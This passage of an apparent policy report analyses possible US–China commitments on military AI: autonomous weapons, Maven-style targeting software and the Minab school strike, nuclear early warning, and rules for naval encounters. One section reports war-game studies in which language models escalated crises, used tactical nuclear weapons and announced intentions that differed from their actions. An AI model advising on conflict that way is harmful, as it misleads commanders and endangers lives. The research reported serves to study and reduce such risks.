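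Accounts differ on the American role. Løvold, whose organization campaigns for a treaty, writes that Washington and Moscow both gradually weakened the text. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering while the Americans sought a compromise, according to a summary of the newspaper's report, Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The two accounts could both be true, since a delegation can seek agreement on a weak text. Before the conference, the United States had largely favored letting each state impose its own controls under existing law (Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026)). During the conference, the American delegation remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty.

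China was among the states that said they supported or were open to a new protocol. This was consistent with its past support for banning weapons that meet its own narrow definition, and it carried little risk because Russia and the United States were already resisting the protocol. China's position does not show which weapons it would agree to restrict.

The American delegation also said, according to the Guardian, that Xi and Trump had discussed human control over autonomous weapons that week. This is a second American reference to the conversation in Bessent's account of Shenzhen, and it explicitly mentions autonomous weapons. But it describes only a discussion, while Bessent said the leaders had agreed.

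In Geneva, the United States objected mainly to binding law. That position does not rule out a promise like the one made in Lima, which has no legal force. Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, considers a global convention unrealistic for now and would like the United States and China to address part of the problem themselves. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, said at the same event that the two countries should lead the rule-making (both views reported in Yang, *‘Machine warfare is coming’*).

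### Accuracy and soldiers' lives

Anyone proposing limits on autonomous weapons has to answer the argument that these weapons could make war less cruel. The US government argued in a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks that better sensors and software could help forces identify military targets, estimate the danger to civilians, and stop or destroy a weapon that had lost its target. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a machine feels no fear or anger and need not protect itself, so it can wait for better information when a frightened soldier would shoot. It can also replace a soldier on a dangerous mission.

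Parts of this argument are strong. A drone that recognizes an ambulance and breaks off its attack is better than an artillery shell that cannot, and a rule that led armies to use shells instead would do harm. But many of the benefits don't require a machine to choose the target. Ukraine's drones became more accurate at hitting vehicles that a person had already picked, and a remotely controlled drone already keeps its pilot out of range. Autonomy makes soldiers safer mainly where jamming or distance would otherwise force someone to go in person.

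Weapons that are accurate in trials may also be less accurate in war, where the enemy disguises targets and behaves in ways the designers did not foresee. A thousand drones with the same software can all make the same mistake, whereas soldiers may not repeat one another's. A lower error rate can still lead to more deaths if it makes attacks easier to order. For example, if human crews hit the wrong target in 5 percent of 100 strikes and autonomous weapons do so in 2 percent of 1,000, the crews make five mistakes and the autonomous weapons make 20.

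These objections support limits on where and against whom armies use such weapons more than they support a ban. They also support testing. The Center for AI Policy has suggested norms for safety tests before deployment, since no military wants a weapon that attacks its own side. The two governments could share that aim while giving up little, but they would still have to settle which decisions people should keep, because tests only measure how a weapon performs.

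### A complete ban

The widest commitment would be the ban on autonomous weapons that the newspaper predicted in 2023. If the two governments used the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, the United States would have to abandon much of what its new command is for, and its ships would lose their automatic defenses against missiles. China would give up what its planners regard as their best chance to overtake the American military. If the governments used China's five tests instead, both sides would give up almost nothing.

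The two countries' official positions leave room only for a commitment without substance. China supports a ban on autonomous weapons on its own terms, while US policy allows them and the administration has opposed binding rules. A US president would probably also need congressional approval to make a binding commitment of this kind, as Breaking Defense noted.

Geiss has suggested a less sweeping idea, a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds that scientists would define. The two countries might, for example, agree not to field swarms that can add new kinds of target to their own orders. A moratorium on something neither army yet has would be easier to accept than giving up a weapon in service, and in that respect it resembles the Lima pledge. But each government would have to believe that the other had not already crossed the threshold, and scientists would have to define the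 threshold before engineers built a system that crossed it.

### Human approval for every lethal strike

A narrower commitment would let machines search, navigate and steer, but require a person to approve each attack that could kill. Which weapons comply would depend largely on when the person must approve the attack. If approval may come before a drone loses contact with its operator, most of Ukraine's drones would comply, as would a missile that homes in on a ship its operators have chosen. The rule would not cover defenses that shoot down missiles and drones, because they aren't designed to kill people.

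The rule would affect weapons that search for targets while out of contact with their operators. In the Taiwan Strait, it would probably disadvantage the United States more than China. Paparo's drones would have to find landing ships in heavy jamming, and their links to distant commanders would run partly through satellites that China could attack. Chinese operators would be closer, with ground stations on the coast and relay aircraft behind them. China would be at the greater disadvantage if its forces had to fight far out in the Pacific, or if American jamming worked better than the PLA expects. Neither side can be sure before a war which of them the rule would hurt more, and armed forces facing such uncertainty usually want to keep the option of using these weapons.

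Neither the Pentagon's directive nor China's 2022 paper requires a person to approve each attack, so negotiators have little official text to build on. Only Bessent's loosest phrase, about "any" military decision, suggests such a rule. The two governments might accept human approval as the normal practice, with an exception for lost communications. But militaries want these weapons mainly because they can operate when communications are lost, so the exception would cover most of the important cases.

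### No autonomous attacks on people

Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has called for a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people, "whether by design or in practice" (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). The International Committee of the Red Cross has taken a similar position since 2021. The law of war is part of the reason for treating people differently from equipment. A tank or a radar can usually be attacked because of what it is, but soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight are protected, and a machine would have to recognize both conditions from a distance.

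A narrow version of this rule would let software look for ships, aircraft, launchers and radars, but not for human bodies. This would constrain forces fairly little in a war at sea and in the air, but more on land. If China invaded Taiwan, its army would have to fight in cities, and the rule would stop it from using autonomous drones and robot dogs to search for people in buildings that soldiers would rather not enter. American marines and special forces would lose a similar option, and so might any force defending a beach against infantry. China, as the likely attacker on the ground, would probably give up somewhat more.

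If "in practice" includes the crew inside a vehicle, the rule would forbid much of the American plan for the strait and come close to requiring human approval for every lethal strike. A landing ship may carry hundreds of soldiers, and an autonomous drone that sinks it attacks them just as much as one that follows them ashore. To get both militaries to sign, negotiators would have to protect people on foot and leave those in military vehicles outside the rule. That distinction is uncomfortable to defend, but engineers could apply it by controlling what the software can recognize as a target.

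Neither government has endorsed such a rule. The Pentagon already distinguishes between people and equipment in one respect, exempting supervised automatic defenses from senior review only if they fire at equipment. Officials could describe a pledge as an extension of that distinction. China's five tests do not distinguish between people and objects, but nothing in them would prevent Beijing from accepting the distinction. The Geneva conference might have supplied neutral wording if the reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" had not been dropped overnight.

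### Human approval before the first strike

The narrowest of these commitments would apply only until fighting began. Each government would promise that its autonomous weapons would not open fire on the other's forces unless a person had decided to fire. In peacetime and during a crisis, armed drones could patrol with their weapons locked until a commander unlocked them.

Both sides would give up little by accepting this restriction. Leaders in both countries want to decide whether to start a war, and a person would approve any planned surprise attack anyway. The main military disadvantage would be a slower response to an unexpected attack. Crewed ships would need an exception that let them shoot down incoming missiles automatically. Drones need it less, because a government can accept losing an uncrewed boat while an officer decides how to respond. The delay would probably hurt the United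 States more, since its forces near Taiwan expect China to move first, but the restriction would end once a commander had responded to the attack.

Official positions leave the most room for agreement on conventional autonomous weapons. The Pentagon already requires a person to decide on the use of an autonomous weapon. Bessent's rule for starting major operations comes close to the same promise, and Xi's general remarks about human control are compatible with it. Neither government would have to support a treaty or cancel a program. The promise could still prevent a drone error from starting a war that no leader had ordered, if the lock worked and the crew knew when to use it.

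Taiwan would be the hardest issue to word. Beijing regards the island as part of China and would reject language that treated Taiwan's armed forces as those of another state. A promise covering only American and Chinese forces would avoid the dispute, but China could then send autonomous swarms against Taiwan's army without breaking the promise. Washington would have to decide whether to join a war in which autonomous weapons were already choosing targets, and the promise would apply only to the first shot between the two countries.

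## Intelligence, targeting and decision-support systems

Decision-support software leaves the order to attack to a person, so armed forces that use it can claim to keep the promise Bessent described after Shenzhen. The United States relied on such software in the war it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. The bombing of a school in Minab, the deadliest known American mistake of that war, appears to have started with a database entry years out of date.

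### From sensor to strike

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, at first by using computers to search drone video. In 2024 Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, fed the system data from 179 sources, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The table shows how an attack moves through the system, based on accounts by CSIS and by Klare in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

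| Stage | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted messages on one map | Decide what to watch |
| Sorting | Finds objects in the images and marks possible targets with a yellow box | Confirm or reject the labels |
| Target proposal | Lists targets by type and ranks them by importance | Select targets from the list |
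| Choice of weapon | Ranks the available aircraft and missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike | Pick one and order the strike |
| Damage assessment | Reviews damage reports and produces a new target list | Judge the results and decide whether to strike again |

If a state promises that a human will make the decision, that promise clearly covers only the order to strike. It does not affect which objects the software labels or misses, or how it ranks the ones it labels. An officer who receives a list of ten targets can reject any of them, but cannot consider information that is stored in another database and was never displayed.

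Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have expanded the software's role in the middle stages. A former Maven technology chief told the journalist Katrina Manson that they help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, develop possible courses of action and find patterns across thousands of detections. An anonymous official told her that the models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. If the gains multiply, targeting is fifty times faster than it was before.

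In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven matched the performance of the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Many of the 2,000 presumably moved data between systems by hand. Automating that work is no loss in itself, but any of those people might also have noticed a mistake. CSIS maintains that Maven speeds up decisions without any loss of rigor, but it supports this with figures on speed and staffing and gives none on accuracy.

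### The pace of the Iran war

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, or about one every 86 seconds, according to CSIS. After 38 days they had struck more than 13,000, or about 340 a day, according to a White House count cited by Klare. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools, which he did not name, did in seconds what used to take hours or days. He also said that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot" (reported by DefenseScoop).

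How much the software contributed to each strike is less certain. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude, the American company Anthropic's language model, which Palantir had built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Pentagon has not confirmed that figure. The claim is also much stronger than CSIS's, because a system can help with a strike without suggesting the target, for example by ranking aircraft for a target that an analyst found years earlier.

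The first-day figure is also a poor measure of how long people spent on each target. The administration had planned the war for weeks, so officers had presumably chosen and reviewed many of the first targets well before it began. They probably had less time later, when damage reports led to new target lists within minutes. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment says that the time operators have to review the intelligence is "exceedingly small", and that mistakes will follow.

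Careful review at this pace would not need many people, though. If an officer spent 20 minutes on each of 340 targets a day, the work would take about 113 hours, or 15 officers on eight-hour shifts. Two independent half-hour reviews of each target would take 43 officers. A large headquarters can assign that many officers to review buildings and other fixed targets. But a missile launcher may drive away in ten minutes, before even the 20-minute review is finished, so speed and careful review conflict for such targets.

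### The school in Minab

Missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school for girls on the morning of 28 February, during lessons. They struck the compound three times, according to Just Security. Counts of the dead range from 156 to at least 175, including about 120 children. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. Air Force Times reported that Amnesty International had found in satellite images that a wall separating the two sites went up between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own website.

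The claim that the US military hit the school comes mainly from anonymous officials. In March, a US official and a person familiar with the targeting told the Washington Post that the initial investigation pointed to the US military and that the cause was probably an intelligence error about the location (report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Pentagon has said much less publicly. Cooper told a House committee in May that the school was on an "active IRGC [Revolutionary Guards] cruise missile base", according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026). That might explain why American forces attacked the area, but not why they hit the school.

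In the fullest account of the cause, the targeting data was out of date. The Defense Intelligence Agency's records still listed the building as part of the base, and officers at Central Command reportedly turned those records into coordinates without checking them against current images. Twenty-five U.S. senators summarized further press reports in a letter to Hegseth and Cooper on 13 July. According to these reports, an analyst noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the targeting database. Analysts looked at the site several more times in later years, but nobody corrected the database. The senators also cited a report that the system had flagged the target information as old and that staff had ignored the warnings for "expediency". They presented all of this as press reporting and asked for the investigation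 itself.

Accounts of AI's role in the Iran school strike differ. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target. Klare, describing a preliminary military assessment, writes that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but also says it is unclear whether AI played a role. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who agreed. O'Connor, summarizing reports up to late November, lists over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings among the causes.

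Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The company has an interest in that conclusion, and the officials who blame human error may have an interest in protecting a program the Pentagon is expanding. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web. The investigating officer reportedly submitted the findings in April, but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

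None of the competing accounts requires the software to have malfunctioned, which makes them easier to reconcile. If a database lists a school as a naval building, a program that ranks targets from it will treat the school as one, and an officer who sees only the ranking has little reason to object. If the report of ignored warnings is true, the software flagged the problem and people overrode it. AI may still have contributed by making the list so long that staff stopped checking individual entries, but nobody has published evidence of that. The Pentagon's findings and the records of who saw which warning would settle much of the question.

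People approved the strike in every account of it, so a US–China commitment to human decision-making would not have saved the school. A ban on AI might not have saved it either. The crew of the USS Vincennes used no AI when it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Semafor noted that comparing old and new satellite images would have revealed the school's new walls and separate entrance, and image-recognition software can do such comparisons well.

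Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such mistakes often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can make the mistakes happen faster if it only copies the existing process. He thinks checking a decision afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine made it. He added that militaries rarely ask for software features that protect civilians, so they do not get them. Palantir has since made civilian protection part of its sales pitch, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

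### What is known of Chinese systems

There is no comparable record for China. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, and if it did, Chinese reporters would have little ability to investigate its mistakes. Outsiders rely on procurement notices and military journals, which give some idea of what the PLA wants but much less of what its units have. The public requests for proposals that AI Frontiers cited also leave out whatever the PLA keeps secret.

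Chinese military writers want much the same things from AI as the Pentagon does. Yuan reports that they expect it to process data more accurately, give commanders a better picture of the battlefield and simulate battles in advance. A March 2026 article in a Chinese command journal applied AI to each step of the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Another article, published in a military digest the same year, described generative AI as a core technology for producing decision-support information before commanders ask for it. According to Yuan, the PLA is increasing its efforts in areas including decision-support systems, target selection at sea, in the air and in space, and the tracking of moving objects.

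Chinese analysts in the same literature also worry that insufficient or biased data will produce wrong assessments, and that neither country can predict what the other's systems will recommend. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Qi Haotian of Peking University writes that a high-speed battlefield could escape human commanders' control or "seduce" them into escalation. American critics of Maven raise similar concerns. Still, a professor's warning is weak evidence of how PLA officers will use the software, just as the Pentagon's ethical principles were a poor guide to how Central Command would handle a ten-year-old database entry.

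### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models behave when they make the decisions themselves. In the best-known early study, published in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, one model played all eight invented countries for 14 turns and chose from 27 actions, which ranged from waiting or negotiating to a full nuclear attack. Some simulations began in peace, others after an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and tended to build up arms even when the simulation began in peace. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most erratic model was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm.

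Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for use on or near a battlefield. Strategic nuclear attacks, which target the enemy's homeland, were rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none surrendered or gave the opponent what it wanted. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but far more aggressive in games with a known deadline.

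The 95 percent figure describes these games and does not estimate what would happen in a real crisis. Payne gave the models nuclear options and had them play to win. No real population was at stake, and the models may have treated the exercise like the strategy problems in their training data. Models are also replaced quickly, and newer ones may behave differently.

Comparisons with people are more useful, because human players also escalate in war games. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to more than 200 national security experts and to several teams simulated by language models. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices changed when the researchers changed details of the scenario.

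Together, these studies are good evidence that a model's advice in a crisis can depend on small changes in how staff describe the situation. They also give reason to doubt that this advice would reflect the reluctance to use nuclear weapons that leaders have shown since 1945. This matters for a system like Maven because its language models help officers develop courses of action. Kimball warns that an algorithm may give commanders under pressure a menu of options that leaves out more creative solutions. Such studies cannot show how often real staff would accept the options a model offers. To measure this, armed forces would have to test the models they actually use, with their own officers, and neither country has published such a test.

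### Early warning and the search for nuclear forces

Most uses of decision-support systems have little to do with nuclear weapons. Errors in counting trucks or translating intercepted messages can be terrible, but they are unlikely to cause a nuclear war. The two exceptions are early warning and the tracking of nuclear forces. AI in early warning can make a leader believe that an attack has begun, and AI that tracks a rival's nuclear forces can make the rival's leader doubt that the country could still retaliate after an attack.

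Missile submarines and mobile launchers deter an attack because the enemy cannot find all of them at once. Suppose a country has six such submarines at sea, and its rival has an independent 50 percent chance of locating each one. The rival then has a 1 in 64 chance of finding all six. If the chance of locating each submarine rises to 90 percent, the chance of finding all six rises to about 53 percent. A seemingly moderate gain in detecting each submarine can therefore remove most of a country's confidence in the whole force. These numbers are hypothetical, and nobody has shown publicly that AI can track submarines this well, but governments keep submarines in service for decades and have to plan for what a rival may achieve in that time.

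China and the United States each fear that the other will use AI to track its nuclear forces, and both are working on doing so. Yuan reports that Chinese analysts expect American AI to find China's nuclear launchers on land and at sea, and to improve the defenses against any missiles that survived a first strike. Yuan also quotes a recent study reporting that Beijing has placed sensors in the oceans and in space, eventually to track American submarines around the globe. Such tracking puts pressure on the weaker side to fire early, and Qi thinks it also tempts the stronger side to strike first. Shanahan thinks the problem is worst when a state connects tracking to automated decisions or launches, because the other side then has even less time to respond.

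AI used for early warning may raise a false alarm about an attack. It can also make false alarms less likely by recognizing a satellite launch or a sensor fault faster than a tired officer would. Whether it increases or reduces the risk overall depends on how often the system is wrong and how people respond to its warnings.

### Which uses could the two governments limit?

Routine analysis is the least promising place for a limit, because neither government would slow its analysts to reassure the other, and neither could see what software the other's analysts use. In a reply to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sun Chenghao argues that identifying targets for lethal attacks must keep a person in or on the loop. Sun argues that some surveillance, reconnaissance and logistics systems could gradually run with humans out of the loop if they are reliable, others can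 verify them, and people can trace afterwards what the systems did. Sun also proposes logs that sort AI failures by type and impact, with regular reports on cases in which a system's decisions differed sharply from what its users expected.

Sun's position is realistic about how armed forces will use AI, and more honest than a promise of control that nobody exercises. Sun concedes that in many systems the human role has already shrunk to formal approval. But the line between surveillance and targeting is hard to maintain in a system like Maven, where an officer can go from a labeled image to a strike order on the same screen. The Minab error seems to have arisen on the side of Sun's line with looser rules, in the upkeep of a facilities database, and became lethal only when someone took coordinates from it. An audit after the strike can find such an error, but finding it before the war would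 have required comparing thousands of old entries with new images.

The two governments might do better to promise checks on targets than a human decision. They could agree, for example, that nobody may strike a fixed target until a person has compared its record with recent images. The law of war already requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, so neither side would be accepting a new principle. Staff would have identified the school if they had followed this rule. But the rule would do little for relations between Washington and Beijing, because it would mainly protect civilians in each side's wars against third countries.

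Limits on tracking nuclear forces would help stability more, but are much less likely. Each side wants to know where the other's missiles are, and Qi expects neither to make unilateral concessions on military AI. Neither side can see most of the other's sensors or any of its software, so each would assume that the other was still tracking its forces. Tracking also has conventional military uses, since launchers for missiles such as the DF-26 serve conventional forces too. Qi's own remedy relies on promises not to use nuclear weapons first, rather than on limits to sensors. China has made such a promise, but the United States has not.

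The governments could instead restrict how their software uses the results of the search. Each could promise that its software would not place the other's nuclear submarines or launchers on a strike list, or assign weapons to them, unless a senior officer had asked for that specific target. This would separate tracking from the automated steps that worry Shanahan without requiring either side to give up intelligence. However, neither side could verify the other's compliance from outside, and planners could quickly reconnect tracking to those steps. The main benefit would be within each military, where the rule would keep a system built for speed from routinely drawing up attacks on nuclear forces.

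A rule for early warning has better prospects. The two governments could promise that an AI system's warning of an attack would not reach a national leader until a person had confirmed it from independent evidence. The independence of the evidence matters more than the involvement of a person. If a system never misses a real attack but raises one false alarm a year, and a real attack comes once in 1,000 years, then without confirmation the leader would receive about 1,000 false warnings for each true one. If officers check each warning against a separate sensor and wrongly confirm only one false alarm in 100, ten false warnings reach the leader for each true one. If they look only at the same system's display and agree with it nine times out of ten, 900 false warnings reach the leader over the same 1,000 years.

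Unlike limits on tracking, this rule would not require either side to give up an advantage it wants. A false alarm is dangerous to the country that receives it, so each government has reason to check warnings, and each is safer if the other does too. The United States already tries to confirm satellite warnings with ground-based radar, which detects missiles by different physical means. China has less need to act quickly because of its no-first-use policy. The incentives are therefore similar to those behind the Lima pledge, although the rule covers an earlier stage.

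The main objection is that the check takes time. Five minutes is tolerable when a leader has half an hour, but it is half of a ten-minute warning, and military planners on both sides could argue that the rule might cause them to lose their missiles before they could launch them. They could reduce the delay by alerting the leader's staff at once and holding back only the statement that an attack is under way until the check is finished. A government that planned to launch before enemy missiles arrived would still find the rule harder to accept than one that was prepared to wait.

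Negotiators would also have to define "AI warning", because computers have processed warning data for decades. A workable definition might cover any report that a machine-learning system produced, ranked or summarized. Staff would then have to disclose the use of AI in all such reports, as Shanahan wants for generative AI, so that an officer did not use one report to confirm another from the same model.

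## Rules for encounters between forces and channels for reporting accidents

Two navies can agree on how their captains behave near each other without agreeing on what either may build. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in 1972, during an arms race, and the United States and China have made several weaker agreements of the same kind since 1998. The drafters mostly had crewed ships and aircraft in mind, so the agreements don't fully cover drones, but both governments have already accepted the principle of setting rules for encounters.

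### The 1972 model

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped each other at sea, aircraft passed dangerously close, and both sides made threatening moves. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted more than two years later. The resulting Incidents at Sea Agreement requires ships to avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations and keep a safe distance when shadowing the other side's ships. It also bars them from simulating attacks on those ships, launching objects toward them or shining lights on their bridges. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two sides also give three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft, share information about incidents through naval attachés, and meet every year to review the record.

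John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. That is an official's impression, and calmer politics may explain part of the drop. The evidence that the INCSEA process lasts is better. It continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, and the *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* records a review meeting in Moscow in June 2016, two years after Russia annexed Crimea. Lehman credited the direct contact between the two navies, which could discuss seamanship while their governments quarreled about other issues.

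The treaty covers drones poorly because it defines aircraft as manned and warships as having a crew under naval discipline. It would therefore cover an uncrewed patrol boat only if the boat counted as a naval auxiliary.

Lonergan uses the Cold War record to judge what similar measures could do for AI. Then as now, two rivals meant to keep competing but wanted to avoid a war neither had chosen. Lonergan expects the current rivalry's politics and the nature of the technology to create new difficulties and some new openings. For example, Beijing sees AI as a risk to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. AI is also harder to observe than a ship's maneuvers. A Soviet captain could see an American destroyer cut across his bow. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief for part of Biden's term, points out in a reply to Sisson that outsiders can hardly tell whether a drone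 runs on AI. This favors rules about what a craft does over rules about its software.

### What the United States and China have signed

China resisted an agreement on military encounters for years because it implied a hostile relationship like the American–Soviet one, according to a press report on the website of U.S. Pacific Command. At first, China accepted only talks. The two defense ministries' *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (1998) lets officers discuss safety at sea but gives captains no rules to follow.

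In April 2014, nearly two dozen countries agreed to the Western Pacific Naval Symposium's *Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea* (2014), usually called CUES (Marshall, 2014, *Pacific Naval Leaders Agree to Adopt Sea Guidelines*). In November, the American and Chinese defense ministries followed with a *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014) and a *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities* (2014).

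| Text | What it asks for | Uncrewed craft |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation agreement, 1998 | Talks on safety at sea | Not addressed |
| CUES, 2014 | Safe distances, radio contact, no aiming of weapons | Includes uncrewed aircraft; does not mention uncrewed ships |
| Rules of Behavior, 2014 | Respect for the international collision regulations, and rules for encounters | Collision regulations cover all vessels under either flag |
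| Notification, 2014 | Briefings on defense policy, invitations to observe exercises | Not mentioned |

CUES and both memoranda are voluntary, and some of their wording is loose. In 2015, the ministries added rules for encounters between aircraft in a supplement to the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior*. Pilots should follow them "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements", as quoted in The Diplomat's *US-China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015). A pilot whose mission is to scare off the other aircraft could claim to comply. Bonnie Glaser, then at CSIS, told NDTV that the memorandum applied wherever the two forces met, but that an aggressive operator could ignore it.

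The supplement is still a useful precedent because the ministries took less than a year to add a new kind of encounter to an existing text. They could add uncrewed craft in the same way.

### A collision in the South China Sea

In May 2026, CNAS asked what would happen if one country's autonomous drone ship collided with another's. The case is harder if one of the ships has people aboard. Suppose an uncrewed American patrol vessel, out of contact with its operators, hits a Chinese frigate in the South China Sea at night and injures three sailors.

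The collision regulations require every vessel to keep a proper lookout, travel at a safe speed and act early to avoid a collision. If the frigate's captain is worried, CUES recommends a radio call in English, on a channel that all ships monitor. Nobody aboard the patrol vessel can answer, and its operators may not hear the call. CUES also advises captains to set their distance according to the other ship's maneuverability, the reliability of both ships' engines, the training of the crews and the other captain's intentions. The Chinese captain can only guess at most of these. A ship that loses its steering should sound at least six short blasts and show two red lights. Engineers can fit a drone with a horn and lights, but if its software misjudges the frigate's course, it won't detect the error and so won't trigger them.

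The agreements offer much less after the collision. Under CUES, the two commanders decide whether to exchange information, and none of the texts specifies who communicates on behalf of a vessel without a commander. Officers could raise the collision under the 1998 agreement, perhaps months later.

The Chinese crew may also want to tow the drone away, as evidence or for its technology. In December 2016 a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone. Its crew acknowledged radio messages asking for the drone's return, then ignored them (Freeman and McFarland 2026, *Seatbelts for Speeders*). Nobody was hurt in that incident, and China returned the drone five days later. CUES treats interference with a naval ship as an infringement of the sovereignty of the ship's country, but lawyers could dispute whether an uncrewed vessel is a naval ship, because the law of the sea defines a warship partly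 by its crew.

The greatest danger is that another drone nearby, or an automatic gun on the frigate, classifies the collision as an attack and opens fire. CUES lists aiming guns, missiles or fire-control radar at another ship among the things a "prudent commander might generally avoid", which is advice to a person. Neither CUES nor the texts of the 1998 and notification agreements prevent a machine from firing without a human decision.

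### Kahl's pledge on weapons in peacetime

To fill this gap, Kahl suggests in the exchange with Sisson that both governments promise human control in peacetime and routine encounters between their forces, such as air intercepts and the shadowing of ships. They would require "affirmative human authorization for any weapons employment", whether or not AI was involved. This is a more detailed version of a promise not to let autonomous weapons fire the first shot.

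The pledge requires "affirmative" authorization, so silence does not count. A weapon that fires unless somebody stops it would break the rule, even with an officer watching the screen. After the collision, the second drone would have to hold its fire until an operator had looked at the situation. If its radio link was down, it could not fire.

The pledge would not prevent the collision, and an angry captain could still order a shot. But it would give people more time to respond and make responsibility clear, because a government whose forces fired could not blame the software without admitting that it had broken the pledge.

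This pledge, too, would need an exception for ships' automatic missile defenses. Ramming, jamming and aiming a fire-control radar may not count as using a weapon, yet any of them could start a fight, so the two sides could apply the pledge to everything on the CUES list of actions to avoid. They would also have to define when an encounter stops being routine. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan might begin as a series of ship inspections, and each side would have its own view of when peacetime had ended.

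The largest gap may be the coast guards. Most incidents in the East and South China Seas involve civilian law-enforcement vessels and aircraft, according to *Code for unplanned encounters at sea and its practical limitations*, but CUES covers only naval ones. Kahl's pledge refers to military forces, which leaves open whether it includes coast guards. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent for a wider definition in their 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities, which counted the US Coast Guard and the Soviet Border Troops as armed forces (United Nations, 1990).

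### What an incident channel would carry

Once the frigate has been hit, Beijing needs to know whether it was an accident. The two governments decided in September 2026 to create a channel for AI incidents but have not published rules for using it. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Qi Haotian argues that the users of such a channel should only establish whether a dangerous anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading", and should not try to solve the crisis or settle blame. Qi lists five facts that the two sides could exchange quickly. The table applies them to the collision, with invented details.

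| Fact to exchange | What Washington might report | What Beijing could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Time window | Lost contact at 02:10; collision at 02:31 | Whether an operator could have stepped in |
| Affected sector | One patrol vessel; eight others use the same software | How many more accidents to expect |
| Confidence in attribution | The vessel is certainly American; the cause is unknown | That nobody is denying ownership |
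| Signs of spoofing | The vessel's satellite position jumped 3 km before impact | That a third party may have interfered |
| Steps to contain the problem | The other eight vessels have stopped | Something to check by radar |

The last fact is the most valuable because Beijing can verify it. A government that had ordered the ramming could also call it an accident, but it would be less likely to halt eight vessels it was about to use.

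Forces need to explain their movements, though. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) describes a crisis simulation in the 2010s in which American players moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines to reassure Beijing. The Chinese players were alarmed because they thought the carrier was now better placed to attack and harder to hit. Eight drones that suddenly stopped could also look threatening. A short message sent at the same moment would make the harmless explanation easier to believe.

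Qi's list resembles the American–Soviet Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, which required each side to notify the other at once of an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that could lead to the detonation of one of its nuclear weapons. Lawfare has suggested that agreement and the 1963 hotline as models for AI. Jiang's proposed military hotline would work similarly. According to AsiaOne, one government could use it to tell the other that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation.

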